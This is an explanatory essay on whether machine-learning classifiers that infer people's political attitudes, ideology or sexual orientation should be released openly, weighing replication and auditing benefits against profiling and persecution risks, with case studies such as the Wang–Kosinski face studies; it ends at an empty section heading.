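# Should classifiers that label people by attitude be released openly?

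## What an attitude classifier is and what releasing one means

An attitude classifier is a machine-learning tool that assigns a text or a person to a category of opinion, allegiance or belief, such as support for or opposition to a political party, a war or a vaccine. Most classify social media posts and comments, though some use photographs or records of whom a person follows. Social scientists build them because surveys are slow and expensive, while millions of people volunteer their views online. But someone could also run the same tool on the posts of named people and list those who seem to hold a given view. Researchers who build a classifier therefore have to decide how much of it to release publicly, and they disagree about this.

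### What goes in and what comes out

An attitude classifier usually takes a piece of text and the name of a target, and labels the text as for, against or neutral towards that target. Researchers call this task stance detection. For example, Allaway, Srikanth and McKeown (2021), in *Adversarial Learning for Zero-Shot Stance Detection on Social Media*, built a tool that takes a tweet and a topic, such as the legalisation of abortion, and returns "pro", "con" or "neutral". The label only makes sense relative to the target. Becker, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DimStance*, give the sentence "We must act now to protect the environment", which is in favour if the target is the environment. The same sentence would probably count as against if the target were coal mining.

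Sentiment analysis and ideology prediction resemble attitude classification but measure different things. Sentiment analysis detects positive or negative feeling in a text, with or without a target. Ideology prediction places a text or its author in a broad camp, such as left or right, or in a party. Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, drew on 227 papers to distinguish these concepts. On their account, an ideology is a stable system of beliefs that a group shares across many topics, whereas a stance concerns one target and can change from month to month. One of their examples is a writer who argues that "a firearm ban will only cause deaths of innocent citizens". The sentiment is negative and fearful, the stance is pro-gun, and Daffara and colleagues mark the ideology as conservative. A sentiment tool would detect only the negative feeling. *Large Language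 Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey of the field, cites the remark that a policy is "harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supportive in stance.

Researchers often infer ideology from stances, reasoning that a conservative is someone who holds a certain set of positions. Each such inference is a further guess, since many people who oppose a gun ban are not conservatives.

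Some classifiers try to measure deeper attachments. In *Language Predicts Identity Fusion Across Cultures and Reveals Divergent Pathways to Violence*, Wright, Lane and Shults (2026) use a person's writing to estimate how far that person's identity has merged with a group or cause. Psychologists link this trait to willingness to commit violence for the group or cause. The scores correlated with the same people's questionnaire results at between 0.31 and 0.55, where 1 would mean that both ranked everyone in the same order. The scores therefore do track the trait, but they are a weak basis for judging any one person.

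### Two ways of building one

The older way starts from labelled examples. A researcher chooses a target, collects hundreds or thousands of texts about it, and has people label each one. Software then turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its wording and, in newer systems, its meaning. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs match the human labels as closely as possible. Finally, the researcher tests the model on labelled texts that were kept out of the training. The usual measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of texts given a label that should have it with the share of texts that should have the label that the model found.

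Allaway and colleagues followed this route with a public collection of tweets on six topics, with 564 to 984 tweets on each. They trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, because nobody can label examples for every subject people argue about. Their model was small enough to train without a graphics processor, but it did fairly poorly on unfamiliar topics, with average F1 scores from 0.31 to 0.54.

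The newer method skips the training. The researcher writes a definition of each attitude and sends it with the text to a general language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which can follow written instructions. In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026), "favor" means the text "supports, approves of, argues for, or expresses a positive attitude toward the target". "Neutral" covers texts that are unrelated, too ambiguous, or merely report information. Other definitions are specific to one target. For climate change, *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) labels both belief in the problem and concern about it "in favor", and both scepticism and denial "against".

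Small differences in these definitions can change the label a person gets. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of what Reddit users think of new data centres, counts a post reporting the rejection of a data centre as against data centres. The same post would be neutral under the wording in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* The rule may be a sensible shortcut for studying public mood, since people tend to share news that pleases them. But when it is applied to one person, it labels them as against data centres even if all they did was share a headline.

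Many projects now combine the two methods. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Oded, 2026) describes a classifier for Reddit comments on the Israel-Gaza war. One annotator labelled 1,057 comments by hand as pro-Israel, pro-Palestinian or undefined. Oded then refined a prompt for GPT-4o mini, a commercial language model, checked its labels against the hand-made ones, and had it label about 38,000 more comments. Oded trained a small classifier on those machine-made labels and ran it on 2.7 million comments. The small classifier was less accurate than the language model (an F1 score of 0.79 against 0.88), but it is cheap to run and stays fixed, whereas a company can change its model at any time.

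How a classifier is built affects what releasing it involves. A trained classifier is a file of weights, which its developers can keep private. A prompted classifier is a page of instructions for a language model that other people can already use, so they can run the classifier once they have the instructions.

### From five posts to one person

A text-level label applies to one piece of writing. A person-level label applies to its author, and researchers usually make it by combining many text-level labels. In an invented example, the person is a nurse, Mara, and the target of her attitude is a rule that hospital staff must have a flu vaccination or lose their jobs.

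| Mara's post | Label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Third double shift this week. Half the ward is off with flu." | neutral | No mention of the rule |
| "Hospital board has voted: no flu jab, no job from October." | neutral | Reports news |
| "You don't thank nurses by threatening to sack them." | against | Criticises the rule |
| "Had my jab this morning. Sore arm, no regrets." | neutral | Favours the vaccine, which is a different target |
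| "Brilliant, fire the unvaccinated. That'll fix the staff shortage." | against | Sarcasm |

Someone now has to choose how to combine these labels. If only the posts that take a side count, Mara is against the rule by two posts to none, or mixed if the classifier misses the sarcasm and puts one post on each side. If the most common label wins, she is neutral. A careless user looking for "vaccine opponents" might treat the rule and the vaccine as one target and list Mara, even though she is a vaccinated nurse.

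*PolitiSky24* (Rostami, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2025) labelled about 8,000 users of the social network Bluesky by their stance towards Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, judging each user's posts together. It collected up to 1,000 recent posts from each user. For each candidate, a search model selected up to five posts that seemed most supportive and five that seemed most hostile. A language model read these together and gave the user a single label, "favor", "against" or "neither", with its reasons, the passages it relied on and a confidence figure. The model was instructed to use "neither" only for users with no stance or an even balance, and to avoid it where strong criticism appeared beside milder remarks. The best model agreed with human experts on 81 per cent of labels in a test sample. Some of the disagreements have no right answer. For example, one user wrote "I will vote for Harris.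 I hate Harris" and explained that a Harris government would be easier to deal with; the model chose "favor" and the experts chose "neither".

Even a perfect reading of Mara's posts would not settle what she believes. She may think the rule will save lives and have written the third post to back up a frightened colleague. She may have changed her mind in November and never mentioned it. In *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish a stance, which is generally a public statement of an evaluation, from an attitude, which is the evaluation a person privately holds. The two are related, but a classifier that works from posts has direct evidence only of the stance.

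In *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) compared the attitudes people expressed on Twitter with those they reported in a survey. The survey covered 1,129 Americans who had volunteered their Twitter names, and five of the researchers labelled their tweets by hand, so classifier error did not affect the results. Leaving out neutral survey answers, about 30 per cent of the people whose tweets looked pro-vaccine or pro-mask had given anti-vaccine or anti-mask answers in the survey. Tweets that looked anti-vaccine or anti-mask matched the survey more than nine times in ten. People who had given neutral answers almost never came across as neutral on Twitter. The researchers sampled supporters, opponents and neutrals in roughly equal numbers where they could, so these percentages would differ in an ordinary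 group of people.

Time explains part of the gap, since many people tweeted months after answering the survey. But when the same people answered two surveys equally far apart, their answers matched each other much better than their tweets matched their survey answers. Joseph and colleagues also point to what people are willing to say in public, since the mismatches ran in a liberal direction on a platform that leaned left. Complicated targets also caused mismatches. For example, parents who complained about homeschooling during lockdown often supported the lockdown. The researchers don't treat the survey answers as the truth, because people misreport their views in surveys as well.

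Aldayel (2019) found in *Your Stance is Exposed!* that the accounts people follow, the content they like and the websites they visit also reveal their stance, and concluded that others could in principle profile people who never post about the topic.

### What a project can release

An artefact is anything a research project can hand over. Each one lets a stranger do something different.

- The paper gives the finding and normally the method. A reader learns that the thing is possible and roughly how to do it, and then has to do the work.
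- Code covers the collecting, training and testing. It saves weeks of programming, but code for a trained classifier produces nothing until someone supplies labelled texts.
- Labelled data let a stranger train a classifier of their own. If the labels belong to people, the stranger may not need a classifier, because the list already exists. The dataset that Rostami and colleagues published has a user identifier, a stance and supporting posts for each entry, and they warn that others could misuse it for profiling or targeted harassment.
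- A prompt is ready to use for anyone with access to a language model, and a new name in the target line points it at a new subject. Rostami and colleagues printed theirs in full.
- Trained weights let a stranger label new texts on a private computer, where the authors cannot see it. Once copies are in circulation the authors cannot take them back. Allaway and colleagues put their models online.
- A ready-made tool, such as a website with a box for an account name, asks for no skill at all.

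Open release means putting code, data or a trained model where anyone can download and use it without vetting. Gated access means giving it only to approved applicants, or letting people use it only through a service that its developers run. One project can do both. Wright and colleagues published their code and trained models, offered de-identified interview and survey data to qualified researchers under an agreement, and emptied several lists of harmful words and phrases in the software they shared. Becker and colleagues made their data public but prohibit commercial and government use, which does not stop anyone willing to ignore the terms.

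### Dual use

The worry behind all these precautions is called dual use. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines it for language technology as the "malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts" whose makers meant no harm. Reuse is malicious when someone applies the artefact to harm any group in society, and marginalised groups in particular. Allaway and colleagues foresee misuses of their own tool that fit this definition well, including its use to pick out people to target with political advertising or disinformation, and its use by employers to look into the political opinions of their staff.

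The definition excludes unintended harm, such as when a faulty classifier misreads a dialect and a well-meaning city council draws the wrong conclusion about what the dialect's speakers want. It also excludes artefacts whose main purpose is harmful. Kaffee and colleagues put software that predicts reoffending in this class, and a tool commissioned to find dissidents would belong there too.

Kaffee and colleagues also exclude sanction from what counts as harm, describing it as violence that those in power regard as justified, such as a government's penalties for breaking its rules. This exclusion fits attitude classifiers badly because, read literally, it would exempt a state that jails its critics under its own laws. The first misuse of stance detection that Becker and colleagues mention is identifying opponents of government policy in order to persecute them. Kaffee and colleagues can hardly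 have meant to exempt this, since in their checklist they ask researchers whether an artefact could serve government surveillance or the oppression of any group.

People who accept that attitude classifiers are dual use still disagree about release. Supporters of open release would publish every artefact so that others can check the work and build on it. Those in the middle would publish the finding but withhold the data, prompts or weights that together make a working tool. Advocates of restriction would give artefacts only to approved users, or publish nothing if the danger is grave enough.

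## The case for open release

Supporters of open release argue that it lets other scientists check results and lets outsiders find errors and biases that the developers missed. They also argue that it lets researchers with little money and no contacts at a social media company study subjects such as polarisation and extremism, and that it stops governments and companies from being the only ones who can do this kind of analysis. Some of these aims can be met by releasing only the code, or by providing a set of test texts and somewhere to submit them, without making the trained classifier available to download.

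### Checking a result

A study of how many posts support each side in a war relies on thousands of labels that nobody has reviewed one by one. To check the study, another researcher has to run the same classifier on the same posts. In *Political DEBATE*, Burnham, Kahn and colleagues (2024) argue that closed commercial language models make this difficult. The companies do not archive old versions for replication, so the same prompt may produce different labels a year later. They also keep their training data secret and charge for use. Burnham and colleagues conclude that researchers should use open models where they can and justify any use of a closed one.

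Burnham and colleagues built two small open classifiers. A user supplies a text and a statement about it, such as "The author of this text supports a carbon tax", and the classifier judges whether the text supports the statement. They published the weights and the training data, about 200,000 political documents, and promised to keep old versions available. They found many of their sources in replication archives and public repositories, so their project depended on data that others had released.

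Checking a published result exactly requires the code, the texts and the same version of the classifier. The texts are often the hardest to share because they come from identifiable people. In the 2026 identity-fusion study, Wright and colleagues released their models openly but give the participants' data only to approved researchers. Anyone else can use the models to score new people, but cannot check how well the scores matched the participants' questionnaires. If checking were the only purpose of release, the models could also be limited to approved researchers.

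A partial release is enough for some checks. Pathak, Madani and Joseph (2021) published the numbers behind the graphs in *A Method to Analyze Multiple Social Identities in Twitter Bios*, along with the hand-made labels behind its agreement scores. Readers can redraw the graphs and recompute the scores without seeing the million or so profiles in the main dataset.

### Finding faults

A serious weakness in the Violence Risk Index came to light because outside researchers could run it. Julia Ebner, Christopher Kavanagh and Harvey Whitehouse designed the index to estimate from people's writing how likely they are to commit violence for a cause. It searches a text for listed words and phrases, including family terms that people apply to their group, and combines the counts into a weighted score. The designers drew up the lists from more than 4,000 pages of manifestos and published them with one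 of their papers.

In *Cognitive Linguistic Identity Fusion Score (CLIFS)*, Wright, An and Ahn (2025) used this material to test the index. They took 15 manifestos that Ebner's team had sorted into violent, extreme and moderate, cut them into passages of about 300 words, and drew 657 passages of each kind. The index sorted the test passages with an F1 score of 0.18, which is what a program would get by putting every passage in the same category. They also tested the index's identity fusion component on essays by 871 people who had filled in the standard fusion questionnaire, and the two sets of scores were uncorrelated (−0.021). These results undermined the index but supported an older published word-counting measure, which had a correlation of 0.278 on the same essays, within the range its developers had reported.

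The index's designers removed thousands of false matches by hand before scoring. Wright and colleagues left out this step, which nobody could do for millions of posts. Their F1 score of 0.18 shows that the index fails as an automatic tool, but an analyst who did the filtering might still find it useful.

Wright and colleagues also had a rival tool to promote, the Cognitive Linguistic Identity Fusion Score (CLIFS), which they report improved the prediction of violence risk by more than 240 per cent. That figure compares an F1 score of 0.62 with the old index's 0.18. But most of the gain came from feeding the old index's outputs to a learning algorithm, which raised the score to 0.53 without CLIFS. Adding CLIFS then raised it by about 17 per cent. Passages from the same manifesto could also appear in both the training and the test material, so the algorithm may partly have learned to recognise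 15 authors' styles. Because the CLIFS code and models are public, someone with no stake in either tool can investigate this.

A much larger test covered hate-speech detectors, which resemble attitude classifiers because they label texts as hostile to a group. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 240,000 random tweets from a single day, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and had three people label each one. They tested up to five public detectors per language, chosen by number of downloads, along with two general language models and Perspective API, Google's free scoring service. They measured average precision, which is high when a detector ranks hateful posts above the rest. It averaged 87.2 per cent on artificial test sentences and 40 per cent on the datasets that academics normally use, but only 9.4 per cent on the random tweets.

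This is partly because hate was rare, at about 0.7 per cent of tweets, while offensive language was much more common and the detectors often confused the two. A developer who tests only on the usual academic datasets would not see how bad the problem is. Tonneau and colleagues also could not say how the platforms' own detectors would have done, since companies rarely publish them.

Reuse has exposed faults in stance detection too. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025), a study of political bias in language models, first used an earlier stance-labelling method built on the public model BART-Large. The method's labels matched human labels too poorly to use, so the researchers trained a replacement on 1,320 labelled answers. The failure may be specific to the answers in this study, which were written by language models.

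Outsiders must be able to run a classifier to find its faults, but they do not always need its weights. *HateCheck* (2020), a public set of short test cases with known right answers, showed that academic detectors and two commercial ones reacted too strongly to particular words and did badly on posts that quoted or negated hate to oppose it. Testers can run this kind of check by submitting texts and reading the labels.

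Weights have one advantage over a service in that sensitive texts never leave the researcher's computer. Wright and colleagues make this point about CLIFS, calling local use crucial for private data.

### The closed antisemitism detectors

When developers don't share their classifiers, other researchers can struggle to test them. *Algorithms Against Antisemitism?* (Steffen, Pustet and Mihaljević, 2024) describes detectors for antisemitic posts that three organisations monitoring online hatred had reported building: the Anti-Defamation League, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and Fighting Online Antisemitism. The organisations used them mainly for their own research and monitoring, and other researchers could not readily get access. Steffen and colleagues presumed that these specialised tools worked better than general ones, but had no practical way to check.

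There was good reason to test the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's detector for antisemitic German YouTube comments. The institute had trained it on comments first filtered by keyword, such as words relating to Jews or Israel. Filtering speeds up labelling because it raises the share of antisemitic comments, but a detector trained this way may do worse on ordinary discussions. In the collection that Steffen and colleagues used, 969 of 3,491 antisemitic comments contained no variant of "Jew" or "Israel".

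Because Google offered Perspective API to everyone, researchers could test it on about 57,000 comments that experts had labelled. Three-quarters of the antisemitic comments scored below 0.5 for toxicity, a typical threshold for calling a text toxic. Comments that were not antisemitic had a median "identity attack" score of 0.59 if they mentioned Jews or Israel and 0.15 if they did not. A moderator who relied on the service would miss most of the antisemitism and might remove harmless comments about Jews.

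Steffen and colleagues then trained their own detectors, and the best reached an F1 score above 0.7. Because three organisations had kept their tools closed, the team had to repeat work already done, and outsiders still did not know how accurate the closed tools were. This does not prove that the organisations should have published their weights, since a service like Google's, or access for approved researchers, would have allowed the same tests. The case is therefore better evidence against complete secrecy than for unrestricted release.

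### Research without money or platform ties

A stronger argument for releasing weights is that a trained classifier saves a small research group most of the labelling. Burnham and colleagues released two models, the smaller of which can run on a modern laptop. In their tests, the two models matched or outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial model in 2024, at labelling political texts for tasks they had not been trained on. Where a new task needed extra training, 10 to 25 labelled examples were enough.

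Reusing an existing classifier has also led to findings about politics. In *Most users do not follow political elites on Twitter*, Wojcieszak, Casas and colleagues (2022) studied how far Twitter users keep to their own political camp. They drew a random sample of 1.44 million users and applied Barberá and others' model, which places people on a left-right scale according to whom they follow. The model produced scores for 180,203 of the sampled users.

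About 60 per cent of the sample followed none of the 2,624 politicians, pundits and news organisations on the researchers' list. For the liberals and conservatives who followed any, about 90 per cent of those accounts were on their own side. These users shared about 13 messages from their own side for every one from the other. Earlier studies had mostly looked at politically active users, and so gave the impression that nearly everyone on Twitter behaves like this.

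The published results are totals, but the method required a score for each person. Someone with the same model and data could have produced a list of names.

Languages other than English have fewer such tools. Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts*, point out that translating American datasets does not work, because left and right mean different things in Germany. They published code and datasets for placing German texts on a left-right scale, which could save a German research group a lot of work. They hope political parties will also use such tools to understand voters, and their release is available to campaign staff on the same terms as to doctoral students. They also say the method could approximate individuals' ideology from their tweets.

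An openly released classifier is of little use without posts to run it on, and platforms control those. *Platforms as laboratories of the social* found that platforms influence which questions computational social scientists ask and which methods they use. *Identifying and addressing data asymmetries so as to enable (better) science* describes a case in which Facebook supplied data for research on social media and democracy but accidentally left out American users for whom it had detected no political affiliation. Those users made up almost half of its users in the country, and at least 110 researchers had received the data before it was corrected. Releasing academic classifiers would not have prevented the error, because Facebook's own political labels determined who was in the dataset.

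Dedicated weights may also matter less as general models improve. Joseph, Williams and Lazer (2026), in *A conceptual framework for ideology in online discourse*, labelled 62,045 tweets with GPT OSS 20B, a language model that anyone can download and run on a single graphics card. They wrote definitions of 112 values, attitudes, beliefs and justifications concerning race and sent them to the model with each tweet. A researcher with that equipment may get most of what a trained classifier offers by writing good definitions, although Joseph and colleagues did not check enough labels by hand to establish how accurate theirs were.

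### Leaving the tools to states and companies

When academics withhold a classifier, others can still build one. Facebook's data show that the company was already sorting its users by politics. Tonneau and colleagues write that platforms' transparency reports omit detailed figures on how well their detectors work, or present them in misleading ways. If academics also kept their tools private, the public would know even less about what this technology can do and how often it is wrong.

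The identity-fusion research gives some support to this argument, because a state body and a company were involved from the start. The US Air Force's research office supported the 2025 study. CulturePulse, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the 2026 study, funded it. Wright and colleagues recommend the tool to social media companies for narrowing the search for potentially violent users. If they had kept it private, CulturePulse could still have used it, but outsiders could not have checked its accuracy.

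States and companies can still use a classifier after it is published, and they may be able to do more with it than anyone else. A police force with access to millions of posts and the power to arrest people gains more from a list of suspected extremists than a protest group gains from the software that produced it. People who want to contest a label need to know how often such tools make mistakes, and they need access to the particular tool used on them. Independent tests like *HateDay* help to estimate error rates, but an academic's published weights provide that access only if the authority uses the same model.

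### Three decisions to publish

Researchers on three of these projects explained what they released and why. All three made their code public, but they differed on what else to release.

| Project | Public | On request | Not shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues, identity fusion | Code and trained models | De-identified interviews and survey answers, for qualified researchers | Identifiable data; harmful word lists from the older index |
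| Pathak and colleagues, Twitter biographies | Code, hand-made labels, numbers behind the graphs | A random sample of profiles, for replication | Profiles linked to voter records |
| Joseph and colleagues, ideology framework | Code, prompt, definitions, anonymised data | Names of three accounts | Identities of other users in the data |

In the 2025 paper that introduced CLIFS, Wright and colleagues warn that authoritarian regimes could use the tool to single out vulnerable people, mistaking strong attachment to a group ("fusion") for a sign of imminent violence. Strong attachment can also go with cooperation, including with outsiders. The researchers recommend using scores to supplement human judgement, but their ethics statement does not weigh the danger against the benefits of release. The danger is greater because the tool is often wrong. It sorted writers into low, medium and high fusion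 with an F1 score of 0.66.

The restrictions in the 2026 study protect the volunteers who took part, but not people whose posts a stranger might run through the downloaded models. The blank word lists are also a limited precaution because, as the 2026 study notes, the originals remain in a document attached to one of the older index's papers.

Pathak and colleagues gave fuller reasons for releasing their code. Their program splits a Twitter profile at commas, full stops and similar marks, so "nurse, mother of two, #maga" becomes three separate descriptions. They argued that using it to decide who a person really "is", rather than how they choose to appear, would lead to invalid conclusions. This warning is useful to researchers, but it will not deter a persecutor who does not mind mislabelling people.

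Pathak and colleagues argued more convincingly that the program infers nothing beyond what people have written about themselves, so a malicious actor who already planned to use profiles would gain little from it. That is plausible for a program that cuts up public self-descriptions, but it would not justify releasing CLIFS, which estimates something the writer may never have stated. Pathak and colleagues also acknowledged that their life experiences had shaped the decision, and promised to consider requests for changes from people with different experiences. Such requests could still change who gets the data, but could not withdraw the code from people who already have it.

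Kenneth Joseph worked on both the biographies and the 2026 ideology framework. In the later project, he and his colleagues treat an ideology as a network of connected ideas and look for those that hold it together. They hope this will help people argue against harmful ideologies, but recognise that others could use it to find the weak points of valuable ones. They published anyway, expecting the benefits to well-meaning researchers and practitioners to outweigh the risk of misuse, though they did not estimate either.

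One benefit of open release is that other people can check Joseph and colleagues' labels for errors. The language model misread a tweet by an advocate of racial justice, "Race is not real. Anti-Black racism is real", as support for the view that race is a superficial trait. With the code and anonymised data, other people can look for more errors of this kind without knowing who wrote the tweets. Joseph and colleagues mostly left names out, but they named six accounts that they used as reference points for two racial ideologies. They withheld the names of three accounts that they used for white supremacy, because the owners were not clearly public figures, but they offer those names to readers on request and set no condition on who may ask.

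## The case for publishing the finding but not the tool

Some researchers would tell the public what a classifier can infer but not release the classifier. They argue that people deserve to know what strangers can infer about them, especially people who could lose a job or their freedom if the wrong person found out. They also argue that a paper can give this warning without giving anyone the means to do harm.

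The best-documented case concerns sexual orientation rather than an attitude, but it is relevant because the two researchers explained in detail why they published. One of them later used the same method to predict political views.

### Sexual orientation from photographs

In 2017 Wang and Kosinski, of Stanford University, posted a paper reporting that software could tell gay and straight people apart from photographs of their faces better than human judges could. They started with ordinary face recognition software, which turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares the lists to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They then trained a program to tell the two groups apart from these numbers, using about 35,000 photographs from the public profiles of people who had identified themselves as gay or straight on an American dating website.

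Given one photograph each of a gay person and a straight person it had not seen before, the program correctly identified which was gay in 81 per cent of male pairs and 71 per cent of female pairs. With five photographs of each person, the figures rose to 91 and 83 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and human judges did little better. The program did about as well on a separate set of Facebook profile pictures.

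The study covered only white Americans and left out bisexual people. Telling which of two people is gay is also much easier than picking gay people out of a mostly straight crowd. In the researchers' example of 1,000 men, 53 of the 100 the program ranked most likely to be gay were straight.

### Why they published and what they released

Kosinski and Wang write in *Author Note*, a set of questions and answers about the paper, that the results disturbed them and that they spent a lot of time considering whether to make them public. Many countries criminalise sex between people of the same sex, and some punish it with death. Kosinski told Simmons (2021), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that they first showed the results to LGBTQ rights groups and policymakers. They went to a journal only after two or three years, after finding press reports of startups offering this kind of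 technology. Kosinski also found that startups had filed patents for it between 2008 and 2012.

One argument for publishing the finding was that companies and governments already knew what face recognition could reveal but the public did not, so staying silent would have kept the information only from the people at risk.

The evidence that others already had the capability is weaker than this suggests, because a patent or a startup's website shows only that somebody claims to have it. Kosinski told Simmons that he wanted the public and policymakers to know that the startups were "onto something". The startups could use that message in their advertising, and a police force could use it to justify buying from them.

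The researchers also denied helping anyone invade privacy. "We exposed an existing risk, but played no part in creating it," Kosinski (2017) wrote in *A Word from the Coauthor about a Recent Peer-Reviewed Study*. They had used free software, public data and methods familiar to specialists, so they thought the paper gave an attacker nothing new. But by 2021 Kosinski had acknowledged to Simmons that politicians and dictators also learn from studies like this that off-the-shelf software has dangerous uses. Knowing that a method works helps a person decide whether to spend money on trying it.

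Wang and Kosinski put anonymised data and the code for analysing it online, with permission from Stanford's ethics board. Other researchers could use these to check the calculations. They did not offer a program that labels a stranger from a photograph, which is what they meant by saying they had built no tool.

### The dispute over the result

Two American LGBTQ organisations, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, condemned the study in a September 2017 press release, which Towle (2017) quotes at length in *GLAAD and HRC Denounce Study*. Jim Halloran of GLAAD said that the software had detected a look shared by a small group of openly gay white people on dating sites, not sexual orientation. Ashland Johnson of the Human Rights Campaign called the study "junk science" and asked people to imagine a brutal regime using it to persecute anyone the regime believed to be gay. Johnson wanted Stanford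 to distance itself from the work.

The press release wrongly stated that the paper had not been peer reviewed. Stanford's business school defended the publication. Paul Pfleiderer, a senior associate dean, responded that publishing in journals lets other academics scrutinise findings and the methods behind them.

An inaccurate tool can do great damage if the people using it trust it. A regime can arrest people on the strength of a bad classifier, so it is consistent to call the research both worthless and dangerous. This objection applies to the finding as well as the tool, because an official who reads that Stanford researchers reached 91 per cent may believe any salesman who promises the same.

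Google researchers Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell and Princeton psychologist Todorov made a more detailed criticism in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They argued that the program had picked up grooming and presentation rather than the shape of the face. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about such things as make-up, glasses and beards, then used only the answers to guess which woman was the lesbian in pairs of one lesbian and one straight woman. Knowing who wore eyeshadow gave 63 per cent accuracy. Adding six more questions, including ones about hair length, lipstick and working outdoors, raised it to 70 per cent, almost equal to the 71 per cent the program achieved from one photograph.

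Camera angle could explain some of the rest. Wang and Kosinski found that gay men in their sample tended to have narrower jaws and larger foreheads, and suggested that hormones before birth might be responsible. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues thought it more likely that straight men hold the camera lower for selfies, which makes the chin look bigger and the forehead smaller.

The survey shows only that habits could have produced results like these. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues asked people about their appearance instead of examining the photographs in the study, and the 70 per cent matches only the study's lowest score. Kosinski and Wang replied that face recognition software has to ignore hairstyles and make-up to work, and that the outline of the face alone gave over 70 per cent accuracy for men and over 60 per cent for women. This does not rule out camera angle, which also changes the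 outline.

Their better reply was that the cause makes little difference to someone whose photograph is already online. People make many grooming choices without thinking, and a program that detects those choices still exposes the people who made them.

Kosinski and Wang also warn about street cameras and government photograph databases, but how widely that warning applies depends heavily on what the program detects. If it relies on how people pose and present themselves, it may do much worse on pictures that somebody else takes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite an experiment in which human judges identified gay men with about 58 per cent accuracy from pictures the men had posted of themselves, but only 52 per cent from pictures posted by their friends.

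### Political views from photographs

Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, applied the method to an attitude. He used photographs of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom who had described themselves as liberal or conservative. He turned each photograph into 2,048 numbers with free face recognition software, then used logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, to separate the two groups. In pairs of one liberal and one conservative, the classifier identified which was which 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for people in earlier studies. Accuracy fell by only 3.5 percentage points on average when both people in the pair had the same age, gender and ethnicity.

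Kosinski's classifier only had to tell liberals from conservatives, which is easier than labelling a stranger. Most of the photographs came from a dating website where about half the answers about politics were "centrist", "libertarian", "don't know" or something else that was neither liberal nor conservative. Kosinski left those users out, but someone scanning a crowd wouldn't know whom to leave out.

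Kosinski also looked for the features that revealed people's politics. Liberals tended to face the camera more directly and to look surprised more often. Head angle predicted politics with 58 per cent accuracy and facial expression with 57 per cent, but all the features Kosinski could name gave only 59 per cent together. Most of what the classifier had learned remained unexplained. *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, a later study by other researchers, examined which parts of a photograph made such predictions possible.

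In 2024 Kosinski and Wang, with Poruz Khambatta, repeated the political test while controlling for many of the cues that critics had raised. Kosinski described this line of work in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence can predict political beliefs from expressionless faces* as auditing new technologies and exposing their privacy risks. The classifier's predictions correlated with people's politics at 0.22, so they accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, a critique of this research, calls the accuracy weak and attributes even this much to how far people tilted their heads. The two studies measured accuracy differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that the danger is greater for pictures that people choose and post than for identity photographs.

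In a summary for Newswise, a press-release service, Kosinski again denied having created a privacy-invading tool. He also told Simmons that he had not trained the algorithm to predict intimate traits and never would. That is true of the face recognition software, which he used without modifying it. But he did train the logistic regression that turned its numbers into a political label, and together they make an attitude classifier. The denial is reasonable if it means he did not package the classifier for other people to use.

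### Did the warnings produce defences?

A warning is most useful if somebody can act on it. Kosinski's main example of a warning that worked concerns Facebook "Likes", which are users' public endorsements of things such as pages, bands and brands. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, which he published with two colleagues in 2013, used data from more than 58,000 people who had taken a free online personality test and agreed to share their Facebook activity, according to The Week's *Facebook*. The model was 85 per cent accurate at telling Democrats from Republicans and 88 per cent accurate at telling gay men from straight men, according to DeleteMe's *Facebook likes predict personality*.

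Kosinski and Wang write that Facebook stopped showing Likes publicly within a few weeks of publication. They credit Kosinski's work for the change, but the claim rests on their word. About a decade later DeleteMe, a company that sells privacy services, still described Likes as public by default, though it may only have been repeating the wording of the old study. NetFamilyNews reports a different change, in which Facebook made new users' first posts visible only to friends, and credits it to the power of users. Even if Facebook did hide Likes when Kosinski says, the timing would not show that the paper was the reason. Facebook would also have kept the data and could still have drawn the same inferences.

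X, formerly Twitter, began hiding likes from other users on 12 June 2024. Michigan Public's *X now hides your 'likes' from other users* (2024) quotes the company's director of engineering, Haofei Wang, as saying that people avoided liking "edgy" content for fear of trolls or to protect their public image. He did not mention research on what likes reveal.

The change deprived outsiders of useful data, since they can no longer look up everything a named person has liked. But X still has the likes, and the author of a post can still see who liked it. Someone who wanted a list of people with a particular view could post in favour of that view and note who responds.

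Users do not seem to have liked risky posts more often once likes became private. In *When "Likers" Go Private*, Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied 154,122 posts from 1,068 accounts, from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it. If fear of exposure had been holding people back, posts by politicians, extremists and sex workers should have gained likes compared with posts by singers, actors and gamers. The researchers found no detectable increase. In a separate survey of 203 users, respondents said they were slightly more willing to like risky posts in private. Chuai and colleagues suggest that people may not act on such intentions, or that a small number of very active or automated accounts produce most likes.

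### Hiding from a classifier

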